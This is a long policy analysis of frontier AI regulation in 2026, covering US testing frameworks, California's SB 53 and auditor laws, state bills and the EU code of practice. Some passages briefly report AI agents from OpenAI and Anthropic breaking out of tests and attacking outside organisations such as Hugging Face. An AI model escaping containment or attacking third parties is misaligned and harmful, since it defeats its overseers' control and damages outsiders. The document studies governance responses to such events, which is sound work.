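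Lutnick's talk of approving a model also seems at odds with the clause ruling out mandatory approval. The two may not conflict legally, since the clause limits only the order's section on testing, while export controls rest on other law. But a developer deciding whether to submit its next model voluntarily would have noticed what happened to Anthropic. When the order was published, Mondaq had warned that refusing might bring national security scrutiny and that taking part could become nearly compulsory in practice.

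OpenAI said it accepted the restrictions on GPT-5.6 partly because it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. This suggests the order had some influence before the framework existed, by giving OpenAI a reason to cooperate and officials a reason to ask. But the White House might have made the same request without the order.

### The framework since August

The administration finished the framework on 3 August, the Monday after the 60 days ran out, and arranged to discuss it with the industry the next day. An official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Wang (2026) notes in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework.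 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

A commentary in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the secrecy hides very little. It contends that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the framework mainly gives the government early notice of what new models can do, including abilities it may want for its own cyber operations. The argument has some merit, since the order's section on testing sets no safety standard that a model must meet. But early warning for an intelligence agency is different from a test meant to protect the public. If a model did badly, outsiders would not know and could not press for a delay.

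Outsiders cannot readily tell whether the framework has delayed any release, because the order does not require anyone to disclose which models developers submit or how long the reviews take. GPT-6 Astra is an obvious candidate for review, because OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and released it a month after the framework was ready. The 27 days between OpenAI's public warning and the first release would fit a 30-day review, but the company's new security requirements explain the delay at least as well, so the timing is only weak evidence that a review delayed the release.

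De Mooy proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviews, how long the reviews take and what their outcomes are, none of which would reveal how the tests work. She also wants a fixed time limit, after which a developer could release its model unless officials named a law that allowed them to stop it. Without such rules, a voluntary review could last as long as the government liked, as the staggered launch of GPT-5.6 showed.

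The centre that began this work has a role in the framework, but it is losing what independence it had. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some observers told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Others fear that officials might soften its findings to please the industry, which would be hard to prove without published reports.

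The centre's third name, CAISSI, probably followed from Trump's 29 September order on official terminology, described in Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The president's Super Intelligence Force, whose work includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches, could bring a larger change. It has 120 days to make recommendations, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The next president could repeal the June order as easily as Trump repealed Biden's. A law would last longer, and De Mooy points to the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill that would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems.

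### Britain's institute and the missing bill

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute cannot compel developers to hand over models either, but American companies let it test important ones before release, including GPT-6 Astra. It has published findings that those companies would not have chosen to publicize. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of CAISSI, though most of the leading developers are American.

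Testing AI models for dangerous abilities takes skilled people and a lot of computing time. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act, even when they only book a flight. Testers have to check every step the agent took, because it may have booked the right flight but made a serious mistake along the way. A centre with $10 million and no permanent director will struggle to do this for each new model.

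Britain has done much less about legislation. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After it won, the King's Speech of July 2024 repeated the aim in vaguer terms. The government has not introduced a bill, and its AI policy update of 7 September 2026 did not list one.

A week later, on 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. This is broader than the promised law on frontier models. The report adds to the pressure on ministers, but so far it is only another recommendation, which the government can reject.

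The institute's success may have weakened the case for a bill. Ministers can already find out what new models can do, and a law requiring developers to cooperate could damage relations with those that now do so voluntarily. But the arrangement works only while developers agree to it.

### Whether advice or alarm moved governments

One reading of these events is that experts built up the ability to test models in quiet years, and governments used it when they became alarmed. The United States provides some evidence for this. By April 2026 CAISI had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic for more than a year under the 2024 agreements, and it signed agreements with three more companies soon afterwards. Getting those agreements so quickly would have been harder without an institute, staff or an earlier agreement to copy.

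But when Trump's officials designed a larger programme, their order gave the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department, to which the centre belongs, is only consulted, through NIST. The order also calls for a new classified benchmark. If the administration had valued the centre's expertise highly, it would probably have given the centre a leading role, or at least a permanent director.

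Alarm over Mythos Preview explains the order's timing much better than expert advice does. Experts had offered the same advice throughout 2025 and the Trump administration did not act on it, but Trump signed an order within two months of the model's announcement. Even then, support was so weak that he called off the first signing on the day it was scheduled. The order seems very unlikely to have appeared in June 2026 without Mythos or something like it.

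Fear of Mythos does not explain why the government chose to test models before release instead of, for example, making developers liable for attacks. AI safety researchers had recommended such tests for years and may have given officials the idea. But governments have also reviewed technologies with military uses before release for decades, as De Mooy points out, and the NSA hardly needed outside researchers to suggest it. The order's focus on cyberattacks and its classified methods look more like those older reviews than like the researchers' proposals.

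Advice may have mattered more at an earlier stage. Officials were alarmed by the results of capability evaluations that Anthropic ran and published. Safety researchers had done much to encourage the practice of testing models and reporting the results, and without it the government might have learned of these abilities only after an attack. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to test for them, so the researchers' influence is plausible but unproven.

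Britain had a better-funded institute than the United States and the same news about Mythos, but it still introduced no bill, so expertise and alarm were not enough to produce a law there. In the United States, the June order would probably have been issued without the American institute, since other agencies lead the work and the White House showed with GPT-5.6 that it could simply ask a company to wait. Expert advice more likely influenced the May testing agreements, because they extended an arrangement that the American institute had started in 2024.

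## California's frontier AI laws, from veto to statute

Britain has no law on frontier models, and the US government tests them only if developers agree. California, where many of the largest AI companies are based, has enacted three laws since 2025 that apply to such models. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a panel of experts what to do instead. He convened a second panel in the autumn of 2026, and its proposals include several of the measures he had vetoed.

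California also documents its decisions about AI better than most institutions do. Its legislative committees publish analyses of what each version of a bill adds and removes and who objected, so outsiders can see which advice stayed in the bill.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) to regulate AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the whole system down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. A new state board would have set standards for the auditors and updated the criteria for which models the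 bill covered.

Under SB 1047, a developer whose model killed or injured someone or damaged property could have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) describes these penalties and quotes Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024.

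The bill divided Silicon Valley, and several of the largest developers fiercely opposed it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, also lobbied against it. They argued that small companies could build dangerous models too, a position they repeated in a joint letter the next year. Newsom made much the same argument in his veto message. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law that covered only the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used the model in a risky setting.

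The similarity between the two arguments is only weak evidence that the lobbying worked, since many people could have thought of the same objection. Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later is better evidence of his reasons. That law has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If he had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it overlooked small developers, he would have had even more reason to veto SB 53. He more likely objected to what SB 1047 imposed on large developers, including audits, a shutdown capability and penalties for harm, none of which are in SB 53. His complaint about strict standards fits this explanation.

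In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but said any rules had to rest on evidence.

### The expert report of June 2025

To gather that evidence, Newsom turned to Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Cuéllar is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

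In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call their approach "trust but verify". They argue that because developers know most about their own models, the state should require them to publish what they know about the risks and what they are doing about them, and should make sure that outsiders can check those claims. In their view, disclosure is not enough because developers do not fully understand the technology. Thousands of outsiders are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs, and they have no commercial tie to the developer.

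The group had some evidence that developers disclosed little. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about their safeguards and 15 percent for openness about the effects of their models in use. The report also describes how tobacco companies concealed what they knew about smoking, though it adds that AI companies do not necessarily have the same motives.

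The California Report on Frontier AI Policy answered Newsom's demand for evidence of danger mostly by citing the developers' own publications. It cited OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 safeguards that May. Capability evaluations thus became part of the argument for legislation.

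Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill and said almost nothing about whether developers should be liable for harm. A critic in Tech Policy Press complained that omitting liability from a report published more than halfway through the legislative year would probably stall liability bills until at least 2026. The prediction held for SB 53, which penalises developers for breaking its rules but not for the harm their models cause.

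### What the legislature did with the advice

The table compares the report's main recommendations with the vetoed bill and the later measures. The last row covers an SB 1047 measure that was not among the report's principles. For 2026, "law" means the two bills Newsom signed in September, and "proposed" means the recommendations he released in November.

| Measure | 2025 report | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | 2026 |
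|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish risks, safeguards, security practices and test results | Publish safety records with redactions; show the Attorney General full copies on request | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, with no minimum standard of safety | Proposed: the state sets minimum standards |
| Outside evaluation | Support independent evaluators and protect them legally | Hire an auditor to check compliance | State how far outsiders took part in assessments; no audit | Law: the state registers auditors and certifies some of them, but developers need not hire one. Proposed: mandatory testing by licensed auditors |
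| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting people who report dangers that break no law | Protect employees who report violations | Protect safety staff who report violations or catastrophic dangers; contractors excluded | Proposed: add contractors and former employees |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users | Mandatory for developers | Mandatory for developers, open to the public, but only for very serious incidents | Proposed: more incidents, sooner |
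| Companies covered | Avoid thresholds based on company size; keep thresholds easy to change | Based on computing power and training cost; a state board could change the rules | Based on computing power and, for most duties, revenue; a state agency can only recommend changes | Proposed: baseline standards for AI developers |
| Emergency shutdown | Not among its principles | Developers must be able to shut a model down | Nothing | Proposed: developers must show they can do it, and the state can order it |

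SB 53 follows the advice on transparency most closely. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains its capability thresholds and safeguards, how it protects model weights, and how it manages the risks of models that only its staff use. But the law does not specify how safe a model has to be, so a developer with an undemanding framework can comply by doing very little.

Outside evaluation fared worst. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, which was already a generous delay. Amendments of 5 September 2025, six days before the committee's last hearing on the bill, removed them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's authors narrowed it to address its opponents' concerns. They also did the following:

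- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which left outside testers and auditors unprotected
- let developers send their risk assessments of internally used models to the state in confidential summaries instead of publishing them.

The legislature therefore adopted the "trust" half of the experts' approach and put off most of the "verify" half. It also used a threshold based on company size, although the experts had warned that this could miss a small developer of powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. The legislature only partly followed their advice to keep thresholds adjustable. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but legislators do not have to adopt them.

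### Whether the report shaped SB 53

Before the report came out, SB 53 was a bill to protect whistleblowers. When the experts published their final version in June, Wiener said his office was considering which recommendations to add, Pasadena Now reported. By July the bill had been expanded, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that it "seeks to implement the recommendations" of the experts. The dates and the committee's account suggest that the report had some influence. But Wiener had already proposed safety protocols, published records and outside audits in SB 1047, so he did not need the experts to suggest them.

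New York is a rough guide to what California might have done without the panel. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act the same year. That bill also required developers to write safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. California would therefore probably have adopted these three measures anyway. The comparison is imperfect because New York's legislators could have borrowed from SB 1047 or read the panel's March draft.

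The differences between the two bills are better evidence of the report's influence. SB 53 requires a public report on each new model and an internal channel through which employees can raise concerns anonymously, and the RAISE Act, as passed, did not. In its analysis, the committee traces both requirements to the panel's report. SB 53's yearly review of its definitions also matches the panel's advice on thresholds, and the bill lets members of the public, as well as developers, report incidents, much as the panel suggested. These additions are modest, but they are specific enough to be hard to explain without the report.

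The report also made it easier for Newsom to sign a bill by the senator whose last one he had vetoed, because he could say that this one followed his own experts' advice. His signing announcement (Governor of California, 2025) lists transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the law's provisions, and all three were in the report. Anthropic made a similar case in its letter supporting the bill, writing that SB 53 put "trust but verify" into practice and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the 2024 bill.

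Opponents of SB 53, including the Chamber of Commerce and its allies, also quoted the report. They cited its warning about company size to argue against the revenue threshold, and another passage to argue that the bill required developers to disclose too much. Both sides evidently expected the report to influence legislators. However, the legislature yielded to the industry's opposition to audits despite the report's support for them.

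On balance, the report contributed some details and made a compromise easier to defend, but it did not determine the main terms. Wiener already knew from the veto that Newsom would not sign a bill like SB 1047, so some kind of disclosure law was the likely outcome even without the panel. The report may have mattered most in securing Newsom's signature, which was less certain.

### The auditor laws of 2026

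SB 53 was one of several California bills to lose its audit requirement. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists others, including a 2025 law on companion chatbots that dropped its requirement before passage. California had never enacted one for AI. According to the committee, this was because nobody had settled who could audit an AI system, to what standard, or how to keep the auditors independent. The analysis cites a letter in which the Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called the existing market for AI auditing "virtually non-existent".

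That explanation seems too generous to the industry. The trade groups wrote the letter to oppose Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), which would establish a state register of auditors. The Chamber then opposed SB 813, a bill to create the missing standards, unless the legislature amended it. It reasonably objected that the seven-member commission in that version could not know enough about medicine, finance and every other field that uses AI. But industry groups that object to audits because there are no standards, and then object to the bills that would create them, may not want audits at all.

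Newsom signed both bills in September 2026. AB 1405 creates the register and sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to certify "independent verification organisations", auditors qualified to test AI models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The bill's July version described two kinds of standard for auditors to apply: one would test whether a system met its legal requirements, and the other whether it went substantially beyond them.

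Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but they set up the profession that the trade groups said was missing. This removes an objection to mandatory audits, and that may be the laws' main effect.

They will also have to address who pays. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, The Next Web reports. It did part of the work with a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. This does not show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but few non-profits could afford many investigations of that size without the developer's help.

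By this time one leading developer was asking for more than California required. In 2024 Anthropic had supported outside testing but thought it too early to say what the standards should be. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should block the release of any that failed mandatory tests. In an accompanying proposal, Anthropic called for evaluators who were free to publish their criticisms and suggested that the state license them. Five months later, California's second panel recommended licensing too. The panel may have taken the idea from Anthropic, or both may have taken it from SB 813, which was already before the legislature.

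### The measures Newsom reopened

On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed an executive order giving state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. He asked how California could require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks on their safety frameworks, reports on more kinds of incidents, and a "kill switch" for dangerous models. SB 1047 had included outside audits and a kill switch. Wiener said he was glad that the framework he "laid out in 2024 is still being used to guide policy in 2026".

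He has a good claim to the order's content, since its measures match those in SB 1047 and Newsom knew the bill, having vetoed it. But the bill does not explain why Newsom changed course that month. Jefferson Public Radio attributes the order to growing public alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and attacked outside organisations. Days before the order, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and Amodei had called for slower development. As with President Trump's order in June, events seem to explain the timing, but an older proposal explains far more of the content of Newsom's order than of Trump's.

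The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with the state's emergency office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. It is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. Its shutdown proposal goes further than the one in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, which would have required developers to be able to switch a model off. The new proposal would also let state officials order them to do it.

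UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people were losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The emergency office would then investigate what had gone wrong. CalMatters adds that the power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system. The power would be of little use against a model whose weights had already been published or stolen, because the developer could not switch off other people's copies.

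Auditing would also become mandatory. Licensed organisations would turn the state's standards into tests, assess models throughout training and use, and give regulators their unredacted findings. The report also proposes a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. A surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 53 provided for but made dependent on later funding.

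It is less clear who would have to follow the standards. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says they would apply to "all AI companies", while UA.News describes them as rules for major developers of advanced models. The difference would matter a great deal to a small company. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom had criticised a bill for covering only the largest models.

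None of these proposals binds anyone until the legislature acts. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, when they were due back in Sacramento. Newsom will not sign them, because Xavier Becerra succeeds him as governor in January. Newsom's change of mind is therefore less convincing as evidence, since he could endorse strict rules in his last weeks in office without having to defend them against the industry. He is also widely expected to run for president. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that he also urged Congress and Trump to adopt the plan, or at least to treat it as a minimum.

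Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Those are two of the report's main proposals, but his pledge does not include mandatory audits, which the industry had already got removed from SB 53. If a new bill also left them out, that would suggest the second panel had no more success on this point than the first.

### New York, Illinois and attempts at federal override

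The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed was harsher than SB 53. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. It also protected contractors who report dangers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

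Illinois copied California more closely. Its SB 315 applies to large developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires the same kind of published framework, but it also requires an annual audit. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any important departures from it, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. State officials can read the full report, and the developer must publish a summary.

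Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, only months after trade groups had succeeded in getting audits removed from SB 53. The two companies may have changed their minds, or they may never have shared the trade groups' view; Anthropic had supported SB 53. The Illinois audit is also fairly easy for them to accept, because it checks whether a developer follows the law and its own framework, and the developer decides how demanding that framework is.

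While these laws spread, politicians and officials in Washington tried to stop states from making them. When California's first panel reported in June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in Trump's main spending bill, as Government Technology noted. Newsom used the threat as a selling point in his press release, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025). Congress passed the spending bill without the moratorium. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry that suggested it might use its powers to override state AI laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 23 of his counterparts objected that December, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

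Newsom signed SB 53 despite both attempts. The law lets the state's emergency office accept compliance with a federal law in place of the state requirements, if the federal law is at least as strict. It also bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves.

Ideas have also moved from California to Congress. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal centre would license independent verification organisations, a concept from California's SB 813, and large developers would have to hire one to check them twice a year. This version is stronger than California's and appeared before California had enacted the idea, but the draft is still a long way from becoming law.

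### What changed at the developers

Anthropic and OpenAI have published compliance frameworks under SB 53, but both had been publishing safety policies since 2023. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. The law also lets a company meet the reporting duty with the system card it would have published anyway. These frameworks are therefore weak evidence that the law changed much at either company.

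Anthropic argued that without the law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. That is plausible, but SB 53 protects disclosure better than safety. A developer can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's long explanation for dropping its pause commitment is about as much as SB 53 would require in such a case. The law was in force when the Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had weakened or abandoned such commitments.

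SB 53 does require more of developers that had been careless about reporting. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a company can no longer skip the report by deciding that a model is not frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. A large developer that released a model above the threshold without a report on its testing, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now be breaking the law. The penalty is small, though, since a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

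The summaries on internal use are a newer requirement. Large developers must send them to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law may have encouraged Anthropic to cover internal models in its Risk Reports, but the company gave other reasons for its new policy, and it publishes the reports, though the law does not require that. It is hard to know whether other developers now study internal risks more carefully, because the summaries are confidential. The emergency office's first yearly report, due by 1 January 2027, will cover safety incidents in aggregate, without naming the companies.

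SB 53's most useful provision may be that a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework. The White House pledges have no such penalty. California's Attorney General only has to show that the company did not follow its framework, whereas the Federal Trade Commission would have to prove that a company had deceived consumers. SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

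Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, but news reports of the case do not mention SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* says he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which applies to businesses in general. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. His office had also been examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

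Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, so he had an obvious reason to use it if he thought it applied. It probably did not fit well, since most of the incidents reportable under it must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. He is also asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI works. If he wins, the first court order to change a developer's safety practices in California could come from a general business law that did not depend on an AI safety panel's recommendation.

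## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024 and then asked experts how companies should comply with it, whereas California's governor asked experts what a law should contain. The EU's experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025. The Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Following the code is voluntary, but a developer that does so can use it to show regulators that it is obeying the law. Expert recommendations therefore carry more legal weight in the EU than in California or at the US federal level.

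### The Act and the drafting of the code

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Article 55 of the AI Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, which could cause large-scale harm. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate and secure these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act doesn't specify which tests a company should run or how much risk is acceptable.

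The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 but did not change when the duties for general-purpose models apply. The amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. News reports of a delay to the law refer to these postponements. Legislators could have postponed the general-purpose duties as well, so political support for them seems to have held.

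In autumn 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Nine of them wrote the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. They included Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Marta Ziosi, who later co-wrote the study that found companies' safety reporting uneven. They wrote the text themselves, whereas in most other cases people like them could only send proposals to someone else.

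The European Commission let everyone in the code's plenary, a large assembly of interested parties, join the working groups. It also offered separate workshops to developers and to representatives of member states, and the experts planned others for civil society groups and for companies that build on the models. Developers therefore had their own sessions with the drafters, but this does not show what they asked for or got.

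Parts of the code became lighter during drafting. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, while the final chapter has ten, though the drafters may just have merged some of them. The third draft also dropped the "key performance indicators", a clearer loss because they could have let an outsider check whether a company was keeping a commitment. The drafters said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead.

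### What the safety and security chapter requires

A company that signs the chapter first writes a safety framework. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the company to define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The framework also describes the safeguards required at each tier. These tiers are capability thresholds, and the design closely resembles the responsible scaling policies that companies had been publishing since 2023.

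Before releasing a model, the company runs state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again before proceeding. This applies to developing a model and using it internally as well as to selling it.

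On paper, that is very close to the promise Anthropic dropped from its policy in February 2026, after signing the code in 2025. Anthropic can follow both the code and its revised policy because the code lets each company decide what counts as acceptable. A company that never wants to stop could write criteria it expects to meet. But it would have to justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and no voluntary policy gave a regulator that role.

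The company then sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release and without redactions except where national security law requires them. It contains the company's reasons for going ahead, the relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the quality of the tests. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about that late in 2025, but the code requires a company to send an interim report with its reasons for going ahead in the meantime.

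The public sees much less. A company has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only if and as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. Outsiders may therefore learn less from the code than from California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

### How the clause on outside evaluation changed

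The first draft, from late 2024, required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final version is longer, and its provisions have opposing effects.

The final clause is weaker in that companies can avoid the test. An appendix, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), exempts a company from using outside evaluators if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if the company cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The clause also gives the testing to independent evaluators rather than the AI Office, although the Office can still examine a model under its own powers in the Act.

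There are reasonable grounds for both exemptions. Testing every minor update from scratch would waste the time of the few experts, and trade groups in California made a similar point about the shortage of auditors. The second exemption is easier to abuse, because a company could offer poor terms and then report that nobody suitable had accepted. The company would have to defend this claim in its report to the AI Office.

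The final clause is stronger on what evaluators get. They must have adequate access, which can include the model's chain of thought, data on its internal workings and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. That version shows what the model could do for someone who got around the restrictions. After release, the company must also give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable and least restricted versions, again unless the model counts as similarly safe. The company may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and ordinarily may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

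The exemptions seem to have come from industry and the access rules from safety researchers, judging only by whom each favors. But the drafters were researchers themselves and may have added the exemptions because they knew how few evaluators there were. Still, the requirement survived in Europe, whereas California's legislature removed audits from SB 53.

The protection against retaliation partly addresses the complaint by METR's Rif Saurous about pressure on auditors, but it covers only testing after release. Before release, when a bad result could still delay a launch, the company chooses the evaluator and just has to explain its choice.

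Under the code, each model report must state whether and how the findings of outside evaluators informed the decision to proceed, which is central to judging whether outside testing matters. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite worrying results from the UK AI Security Institute, and the public record does not show whether or how those results informed its decision. If companies follow the code, the AI Office will have this information for every such model, though others may not.

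### Who signed and what refusal costs

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 that accepted the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but it considered the code's rules on transparency and copyright harmful, according to Outlook Business.

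Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek did not sign either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta refused and kept its access to the European market, so "forcing" is too strong. But a company deciding whether to sign in July 2025 was choosing between two ways of meeting a legal duty,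 so its signature is weaker evidence of enthusiasm for safety than a signature at Seoul or the White House was.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Providers of models on sale before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as EUbusiness notes. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of 60 independent experts, including Bengio, advises the office.

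The office first used its powers in the last week of August, when it sent two sets of requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty received questions on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

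Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the copyright group included more than thirty companies. They had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks. Some may have been relying on the later deadline for older models. Even so, a year of legal duty without enforcement had evidently not been enough to make all of them publish a fairly simple document.

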